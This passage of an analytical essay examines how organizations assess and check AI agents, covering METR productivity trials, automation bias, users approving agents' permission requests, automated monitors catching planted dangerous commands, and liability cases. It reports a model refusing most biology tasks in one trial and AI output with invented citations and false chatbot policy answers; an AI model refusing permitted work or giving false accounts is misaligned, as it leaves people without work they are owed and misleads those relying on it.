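| Disputed refund | 30% | One-third | 10% | 70% |
| Average error rate | | 14% | 6.4% | 23.2% |

If the break-even error rate is 10%, both firms would reject the agent based on the benchmark, and firm A would miss a good investment. If the break-even rate is 20%, both would adopt the agent, and firm B would lose money. Firm B could still use the agent for standard refunds, but it would need the separate error rates to know that. Gans therefore recommends that developers publish results by type of task, so that each buyer can apply its own weights.

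The bias can also go in the opposite direction, for reasons unrelated to the buyer. According to the appendix to the January version, BIG-bench, an older benchmark with 204 tasks, deliberately includes many rare and difficult ones, so an agent's average there could be worse than its record on ordinary office work. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer, is closer to everyday use because it uses its visitors' own questions. But those visitors may still want different things than a hospital or a bank would.

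The model's assumption that a bigger system is never worse at any task, which implies that an organization can only lose by ignoring an upgrade, is harder to defend. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger AI models can do worse on certain tasks, and some of the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* found that an upgrade broke a working agent. Keeping an old model, or being slow to trust a new one, can therefore be sensible. After an upgrade, what an organization knows about which tasks its agent can do may also be out of date.

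The model also assumes that a system either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, whereas real agents can succeed at a task once and fail at it later. A map could at best give the probability of success on such tasks. Real users are probably somewhere between blind and perfectly informed, depending on how well they can judge where AI helps them.

### How well people judge what AI does for them

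Gans cites *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, as the most direct evidence for jagged performance. The researchers, who included Mollick, gave some of the 758 consultants access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the work and did it 25% faster. On a business case that the researchers designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

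Both assignments looked like normal consulting work, and access to GPT-4 made skilled people worse at one of them. But the researchers chose the difficult case on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often consultants would encounter such cases in practice. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and current models may handle that case easily.

Software developers should be better able to judge, since they can see how long their own work takes. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this at METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers usually used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude models.

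Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by about 20%. If their employers had asked whether the tools were worth keeping, they would have said yes in good faith.

The trial was small, and its developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, so it is weak evidence of how today's agents affect speed. The developers' misjudgment is more worrying, because they had done the work themselves, both with and without AI, and were still wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

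### What later studies changed

In August 2025, after coding agents had become common, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

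By February 2026, METR no longer trusted the design of its experiment (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks that prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. Some participants ran several agents at once and did something else while they waited, so nobody could tell how long a single task had taken.

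METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up by more than the trial measured, because the missing people and tasks were the ones with the most to gain. That is plausible, but it relies partly on developers' own expectations, which were badly wrong in the first trial. A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives those expectations some support. It estimates that AI sped up work by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had predicted it would shorten substantially. Developers apparently had a rough map, in Gans's terms, of which tasks suited AI, but overestimated how much time it would save.

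People's estimates of their own gains have kept growing. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On several questions about the value of the work rather than its speed, the median gains were 1.4 to 2 times. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both could be right, but the trial is a reason to be careful with such recollections.

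People can accurately report that AI made a task much faster even when the result adds little value. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, although the project hardly needs one. Before AI, nobody would have spent the time to build it.

A faster step is also only part of a job. In July 2026, METR modelled a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and other work:

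total gain = [b × g^(s−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(s−1))

Here b is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding becomes, and s is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If coding took half the time and becomes three times as fast, the researcher's total output is 1.5 times as high when code and other work are needed in fixed proportions (s = 0), and 2 times as high when extra code is a fairly good replacement for other work (s = 2). A manager who hears "three times as fast" from this researcher should therefore expect much less than three times the output.

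Some of the survey answers were probably too high. Seven people put their gain at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected. The survey also probably attracted people with strong views about AI, since only about 2% of the people emailed responded.

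Comparisons are more reliable when researchers give everyone the same task, because participants can't avoid the tasks they dread doing by hand. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The trial was a pilot on a single task, and it didn't test how either model compares with working unaided. But it suggests that results from early 2025 understate what the tools of late 2026 can do.

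An individual's accurate report can still mislead a firm. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. As on GitHub, the gains in coding did not fully carry over to software output. With agents, reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A developer who reports writing code faster may be right, but the colleagues who review that code lose some of the time saved.

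Judging an agent is even harder outside one's own field. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI on tasks that were often unfamiliar to them. AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but when they carried out the work, people whose skills were far from the subject did 13% worse than the experts. A manager who watches an agent draft a convincing plan in someone else's specialty has seen only the planning stage, where the gap between experts and outsiders doesn't show.

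These studies measured how people work with AI, and most involved software. An agent that works alone may be easier to assess in one respect, because its owner can count finished tasks without asking anyone how productive they feel, though someone still has to decide what counts as finished.

### Testing an agent on the organization's own tasks

An organization can replace most of this guesswork with a trial. It should draw the test cases from recent records rather than choose them by hand, because people tend to pick typical or memorable examples. If it sorts the cases by type before the trial and records failures by type, it can weight each type's error rate by that type's share of its workload, as in the refund example. The people who will use the output should grade it.

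Such a trial can turn up problems that a general score would not show. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks from its own field and compared it with Claude Opus 5. Over 10,552 runs, LatchBio saw signs that Fable 5.1 reasoned better, but mainly found that it refused a large share of biological questions. It answered only seven of the 100 tasks in one set. These refusals would have made the model of little use to a biology company on those tasks, but a law firm might never have noticed them.

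The number of test cases an organization needs depends on the break-even error rate. For the customer refund in the earlier example, that rate was 2.45%. An agent with that error rate would get through 121 refunds without a mistake about 5% of the time, so an organization needs at least 121 correct refunds in a row to be reasonably confident that the true rate is lower. For the expert analysis, with a break-even rate of about 77%, three good results in a row are enough. Expensive work is therefore often cheaper to test than routine work, even though each case costs more. However, any trial of an affordable size is likely to miss rare disasters.

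The 121 refunds must all be different, because running one refund 121 times would show only that the agent can do that refund. Running each refund several times shows whether the agent fails on particular tasks or by chance. If it fails every time on refunds in foreign currencies, the organization can send those to a clerk, but it can't do the same with failures that happen by chance. Five runs of each case are enough for a rough estimate, and every run should count towards the result.

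Testing each type separately also requires many more cases. An organization with ten types of refund that wants the same confidence about each one needs 1,210 cases, and it may not see enough of the rarer types in a year. It can start with the most common types and leave the rest to people, as long as it doesn't take a lack of evidence about those types as a sign that the agent fails at them.

A trial shows how one version of an agent performed on one period's work, so the organization should keep the cases and run them again when the model or the workload changes. The new trial should include the types of case that the agent failed last time. If the agent works on copies of those cases while staff handle the real ones, the organization can see whether the agent has improved without its mistakes reaching customers.

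## How well people check agents' work

A trial can show an organization how often an agent fails, but not which future outputs will be wrong. Organizations usually deal with this by having someone review the output before it takes effect, as in the survey by Pan and colleagues.

A reviewer has to catch most of the errors and still take much less time than doing the work by hand would. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 2% means catching nine errors in ten. With that catch rate, the agent in the $800 analysis example gained the firm $701 per analysis. A reviewer who caught only four in ten would reduce the gain to $281, and one who caught none would turn it into a loss of $55.

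### Why a worker may choose not to check

The person who checks an agent's work bears the effort, while most of the benefit goes to the employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who either does a task by hand or gives it to an AI, and who then decides how hard to check the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. With the paper's default numbers, the payoffs are

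worker's payoff = 8 × p − 6 × (1 − p) − cost

institution's payoff = 14 × p − 12 × (1 − p) − 0.3 × cost

Here p is the chance that the task succeeds, and cost is the worker's effort. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. The institution also bears 30% of the cost. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time with no effort from the worker.

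The table shows the payoffs for a worker who finds the task fairly laborious (a manual cost of 4) and is poor at spotting errors.

| Choice | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 4 = 0.5 | 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 4 = 6.3 |
| AI, no check | 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1 | 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9 |
| AI, full check | 8 × 0.725 − 6 × 0.275 − 1.4 = 2.75 | 14 × 0.725 − 12 × 0.275 − 0.3 × 1.4 = 6.43 |

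The worker does best by delegating without checking, which is the worst outcome for the institution. The best outcome for the institution is a full check, but that would leave the worker 0.35 worse off than not checking.

The last row depends on α, the worker's skill at spotting errors. A check with effort s, from 0 to 1, lowers the worker's payoff by s and finds an error with probability 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs). The worker in the table has an α of 0.2, so a full check finds only 29% of the AI's errors. Finding an error is worth 6.5 to this worker, because redoing the task succeeds 75% of the time, success is worth 14 more than failure, and the work lowers the payoff by 4. The AI makes an error 35% of the time, so a check that found every error would be worth 0.35 × 6.5 = 2.275. The first bit of effort finds errors at a rate of 2α, so checking is worthwhile only if 2.275 × 2α is greater than 1, which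 requires an α above about 0.22. At 0.2, the worker's best choice is not to check at all.

Small differences in skill can also change a worker's behavior abruptly. The payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks the worker delegates, so the best choice is to delegate either none or all of them. For someone poor at checking, the two choices are equally good at a manual cost of 1.4. A worker with a cost of 1.39 does everything by hand, while a slightly slower colleague with a cost of 1.41 delegates everything and checks nothing. The institution gets 7.1 from the first and 4.9 from the second, though neither worker overtrusts the AI or misjudges its error rate. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which delegating becomes steadily more of a nuisance as the share grows. Some workers then delegate only part of their work, but the model still produces too much delegation.

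For the same reason, buying a better AI can lower the quality of the work. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. A worker who is poor at checking and has a manual cost of 1 used to do the task by hand, for a payoff of 3.5, but now delegates it, for a payoff of 3.8. The institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2 because the worker succeeded 75% of the time and the AI succeeds only 70% of the time.

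Paying people to check helps if the employer can see them doing it. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the threshold for checking from 0.22 to about 0.18. But the worker in the table would then check only lightly. This would raise the institution's payoff from 4.9 to about 5.2, still well below the 6.3 it gets from manual work.

Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible, so the example doesn't show how common such workers are. They also fitted the model to the records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases. With the AI's output on screen, the clinician did so in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. The drop in accuracy amounts to two cases, which illustrates the trade-off but hardly proves it.

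### Automation bias

People may also fail to check because they trust the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed data labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, as Huang and colleagues' model would predict. They also corrected fewer if they viewed AI favorably, which the extra effort doesn't explain.

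Some of the largest effects of wrong AI advice come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any. The review adds that people defer more when the advice is harder to verify.

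Deferring to an AI is sometimes the right choice. Someone who is right 80% of the time and can't tell good advice from bad should follow an AI that is right 95% of the time. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong by design, so the study measures how people respond to bad advice, not how much harm a more accurate system would do.

An older experiment suggests that people pay less attention as the AI gets better. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes each, with AI recommendations of varying quality. They had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which was not obvious from the applications (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). Harvard's D3 Institute reports that recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically. Mollick writes in Big Think that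 recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with the poorer AI or none. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that a better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, much as in the model by Huang and colleagues.

Most of the evidence against automation bias comes from experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no bias in four. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that matched their work, and where other studies did find the bias among such experts, it was much weaker. Some apparent bias may therefore come from people having no reason to check carefully. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study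 of pathologists, describes earlier evidence as inconclusive on the usual explanations for poor checking: inexperience, mental workload and time pressure.

### Experiments with people supervising agents

An agent returns finished work instead of a suggestion, so its supervisor has more to look through and may not know where to start. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six small Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third it contained an error that the automatic checks detected, and in the rest it contained one that they missed. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

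The programmers fixed the hidden error in only 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five 79% of the time, so an employer would have learned very little by asking them whether the code was ready. The time they spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

People with more skill at the underlying work fixed more of the hidden errors. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Firms that replace people who can do a job with people who are good at managing agents may therefore catch fewer of the agents' mistakes.

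A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a task with a hidden error came straight after one with a visible failure, participants fixed the error in 12 of 24 cases. When a task the agent had done correctly came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people quickly become less careful when an agent works reliably. Feedback may have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could account for some of the increase.

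It is hard to improve checking by showing supervisors more of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 employees of a large technology company as they supervised a web-browsing agent on three tasks at once. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. The worst results came on a task to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, which went wrong in ten of 12 attempts. The agent listed its steps and took screenshots, but participants found the record long and repetitive.

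The researchers then built a display that showed the requirements of the task and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. One bad step in an otherwise sensible process can produce a wrong answer, so a summary of the process is weak evidence that the answer is right.

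### How often people approve what agents do

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are routine and a careful person would approve them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do object when the question seems worth their time.

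To test whether people notice bad requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, so real users might do better. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing human approval with an automated check. But even if real users refused three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still approve most of them.

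Many users have stopped answering agents' permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking before it runs shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

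Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than newer users, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, and watching may be a better use of attention than answering hundreds of approval requests. But it only works if someone is actually watching and notices a problem before the agent has acted on it.

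*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords, without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. A command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code, so code review would not catch it. Only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of what the agent had done.

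Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. The sample was not representative, and people were describing their own habits, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

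Outside coding, most of the evidence concerns whether a person is involved, not how closely that person checks the work. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, based on limited information. A human appeared to be in the loop for 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that 0.8% is right, it helps explain why organizations can tolerate weak checking, since they can undo most mistakes once someone notices them. People appeared to be involved in 67% of actions in complex work, compared with 87% in the simplest. Complex work has more steps to approve, so people are more likely to give up approving them, and its errors are also harder to find.

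### Twice the code and no more reversions

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that firms relying heavily on agents aren't in visible trouble, even if people check the agents' work badly. It covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer ordered a doubling of output with AI in June 2025. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the company had labeled about 90% of them as written by AI.

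| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with AI reviewers. Because there were so many more pull requests, the number that received a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

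The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change nevertheless fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious errors, cutting their share of the work this much should have let some through, and developers would probably have had to reverse them. The result therefore supports the company's decision. Perhaps much of the old reviewing caught little, or the AI reviewers caught enough to make up for it.

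However, the share of changes that are reversed can stay steady while problems increase. If developers make twice as many changes and reverse the same share, reversions double too, although here reversions per developer rose by less, to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. The share of reversions also leaves out code that works today but is hard to change next year.

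People can only reverse an error they notice, and the company now had fewer people reading each change. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an error at Lovable, a service whose agent builds apps for people. The agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and nobody noticed the mistake before it reached more than 170 apps. An app with this flaw works normally for its owner, who therefore has no reason to reverse anything.

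He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. Output increased only slightly in its older code.

The shift away from human review is more mixed in public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations that develop AI in the open. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI and a somewhat smaller share of those that did, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very active contributors seem to account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people and AI wrote a change together, project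 members usually closed it without explicit review. Such changes got through faster and with less scrutiny when they came from newcomers than when they came from core members.

### Checking by a second AI

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, and it can read every change. In Anthropic's test with the planted commands, the automated check blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The automated check did no worse late in a session. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model did the grading and users may choose manual approval for riskier work. There is still a strong case for using the automated check to spot dangerous commands.

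Unlike a reviewer of finished work, that check looks only for actions that are destructive or irreversible or that reach outside the user's own systems. It would not block a spreadsheet merely because a total was wrong. He and colleagues show that AI reviewers took over much of the reading at one company, but they do not show what share of the errors those reviewers caught. The automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built for freelance projects passed almost three times as many of one model's projects as human evaluators did.

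A second checker helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of this for a person and an AI. The AI check let 116 dangerous commands through, and human testers refused only six of them, or 5%. If the testers' failures had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have refused about 16. Some commands were evidently harder for both to recognize as dangerous, and using both checks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

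Two AI systems could easily overlap more than that, especially if they run on the same model or learned from similar data. They may also share a source of error outside the model. Suppose a company forgets to update the refund policy that its agent reads. A second AI that reads the same document will approve every wrong refund, even if its model comes from a different developer. A program that compares each refund with the customer's payment might catch some of these errors, because it uses different information.

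A checker can also go wrong by trusting another checker. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether an AI that audits code for security holes relies too much on the assurances of a conventional scanning program. One remedy it tests comes from research showing that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. With agents, this would mean giving the checker the original request and the finished work, but not the agent's account of why the work is correct. This takes longer, and on a large task it may mean redoing much of the work.

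An employer can measure how good its checks are by copying the experiments, planting known errors among real outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 45 of 50, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 78% and 97%. The same test works for people and for AI reviewers. It also gives the employer a result to reward, since nobody can see how carefully someone has read a page. However, the employer can only plant kinds of error that somebody has already thought of, and an agent may make others.

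## Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

A firm that knows its reviewers miss errors has little reason to improve their work if someone else bears most of the loss. When the firm decides whether an agent is worth using on a task, it will count only the part of each loss that it bears itself. The rest is an externality, a loss that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

In the customer refund example, each wrong refund costs $200, and using the agent without a check loses an average of $1.10 per refund. Suppose customers bear $180 of that $200, because few notice the mistake or complain, and the firm bears the other $20.

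| Arrangement | Firm's gain per refund | Customers' gain per refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with no check | $3.40 | −$4.50 | −$1.10 |
| Agent with a $1 check that catches 90% of errors | $2.83 | $0.36 | $3.19 |

The firm makes 57 cents more per refund by skipping the check, but this leaves its customers $4.86 worse off. It would pay for the check only if it bore at least about $41 of each $200 loss. Its managers could know the agent's exact error rate and still skip the check, even though customers lose more than the firm gains, so a better trial would not change their decision.

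### When automation gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this argument to the whole economy. In their model, computing power keeps making automation cheaper, while the cost of checking depends on people:

cost of checking = w × t ÷ S

A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, but an investor may need years to find out that a start-up was a bad investment. Whoever approves the investment stays responsible for it all that time, so approval can be expensive even if reading the proposal takes an hour.

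A firm in the model uses an agent when it costs less than a worker. It checks the result only if checking costs less than its checking budget, the most it is willing to spend on making sure. These two conditions divide all tasks into four zones:

| Zone | Is an agent cheaper than a worker? | Is checking affordable? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No |
| Human artisan | No | Yes |
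| Pure tacit | No | No |

The danger lies in the runaway risk zone, where a firm uses the agent without checking its work because the check would cost more than the firm's own share of the losses from a failure. One of the paper's examples is a huge AI-written code base that nobody can afford to audit line by line.

Suppose agents are cheaper than workers on 40% of tasks, and people can afford to check half of those tasks and half of the rest. Then 20% of tasks are in the safe zone and 20% are in the risk zone. In the simplest version of the model, doubling computing power doubles the share of tasks that agents do more cheaply, to 80%. The safe zone and the risk zone each grow to 40% of tasks, even though people can still check the same share of tasks as before.

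Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality:

harm = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

Suppose people can feasibly check 70% of the work agents do, and agents score 90% on a measure of how closely they do what people intended. Then 10% of the unchecked 30%, or 3% of all the agents' work, uses up resources without serving its purpose. Unlike pollution, which is visibly separate from the product, this harm looks like ordinary output, and firms count it as production until the mistake shows.

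Checking may also become more expensive, because people learn to check work partly by doing the work themselves. If agents take over half of the practice that beginners used to get, and nothing replaces it, the model's stock of experience eventually halves. The cost of checking then doubles under the formula above, unless experts' wages change too.

### What the model proves and what it predicts

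Catalini and colleagues prove from their equations that more computing power widens the range of tasks on which agents are cheaper, while human experience limits the range that people can afford to check. They also prove that this experience falls if automation displaces routine work and people don't get enough practice in other ways, and that a larger checking budget never reduces the share of agents' work that people can check.

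The paper sketches, but does not prove, an extension in which making firms liable enlarges that budget. It also only sketches the argument that firms check too little when they bear only part of the harm. In the sketch, a firm weighs its own cost of checking against its share of the benefit. If the cost of each extra unit of checking rises steadily while the harm it prevents stays the same, a firm that bears a fifth of the harm does a fifth of the checking it would do if it bore all the harm.

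Catalini and colleagues forecast that a few large firms will dominate the business of guaranteeing agents' work, and that investors will value AI companies more like insurers. They also warn of a "Hollow Economy" in which measured output rises sharply while people lose control of what agents produce. Their model shows how this could happen, but not how likely it is or how much of today's work is already in the risk zone.

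Much depends on whether AI can do the checking. Catalini and colleagues assume in their model that AI checkers are cheap but add a lot of risk, because they tend to share the blind spots of the agents they check. That looks too pessimistic for at least some errors, since Anthropic's automated check caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did. The researchers also accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. If more work becomes like that, the risk zone could shrink even as agents spread.

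### When competition makes suppliers check

Customers can sometimes punish careless suppliers without going to court. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a market in which suppliers buy AI-generated answers, check them and resell them. Customers can't see how carefully a supplier checks, but they leave for good after one hallucination (a false answer that the AI presents as true).

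Suppliers do no checking if customers never come back anyway, because it would add costs without adding revenue. Repeat customers give a supplier something to lose, but only if it makes a profit on them. The price therefore has to cover the model's fee, the cost of checking and a profit margin large enough to be worth protecting.

In the paper's numerical example, an unchecked model gives false answers 20% of the time and costs 0.05 per answer, where 1 is the value of a correct answer to a customer with little at stake. At the highest level of checking in the example, the paper's formulas give a checking cost of 0.49, a margin of 0.33 and a price of 0.87. This assumes that suppliers value next period's income at 95% of today's. At 75%, the same checking would require a margin of 1.24 and a price of 1.78. If a buyer bargains the supplier's profit down to nothing, the supplier no longer has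 a reason to check.

Suppliers check more when a larger share of their customers have a lot at stake. In the example, these customers gain 3 from a correct answer and lose 10 from a false one, while the others gain 1 and lose 1.5. Once high-stakes customers make up more than about 26% of the market, suppliers also switch to a more expensive model that makes fewer errors. Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that fields like law and medicine will get more carefully checked AI services and pay more for them.

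But all customers in the model get the same contract, so those with little at stake limit how much checking the others can have. In the paper's example, by its formulas, checking stops increasing when the price would drive the low-stakes customers away. The formulas imply that about 5% of answers are still false at that point, although the paper gives a figure below 2%.

The result also depends on the buyer noticing every false answer and suffering the harm. Someone who buys an AI service to process other people's benefit claims may do neither. Errors that take years to show would also weaken the buyer's threat to leave, for the same reason they make checking expensive in Catalini and colleagues' model. But new customers in this model never hear about earlier failures. If word got around, a supplier could lose many customers over one error, which would give it more reason to check.

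### Air Canada and its chatbot

A customer who loses money because of an agent's mistake usually has to work to get it back. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after they had traveled, but it linked to a page stating that they could not apply after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within a week and spent about three months asking for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

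In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers have no duty to check one part against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

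This chatbot only gave advice, but the reasoning should apply at least as strongly to an agent that issues the refund itself. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that defense because the airline never submitted a copy of the relevant part, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-written clause could have protected the airline.

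The ruling puts the loss on the airline only when a customer pursues it. If 100 passengers had each lost C$650.88 and only Moffatt had brought a claim, the airline would have paid about 1% of their losses. An airline that expected this would have little financial reason to check its chatbot's answers carefully. Embarrassment may be a stronger reason. A year before the ruling, after Moffatt sent a screenshot, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said it had noted the problem for an update.

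### Deloitte's report and invented citations

Organizations can also bear the losses. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how a researcher found invented references in a report that Deloitte's Australian firm wrote for the government. The report reviewed the computer system that automates penalties in Australia's welfare program. According to CFO Dive, the errors included academic papers that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

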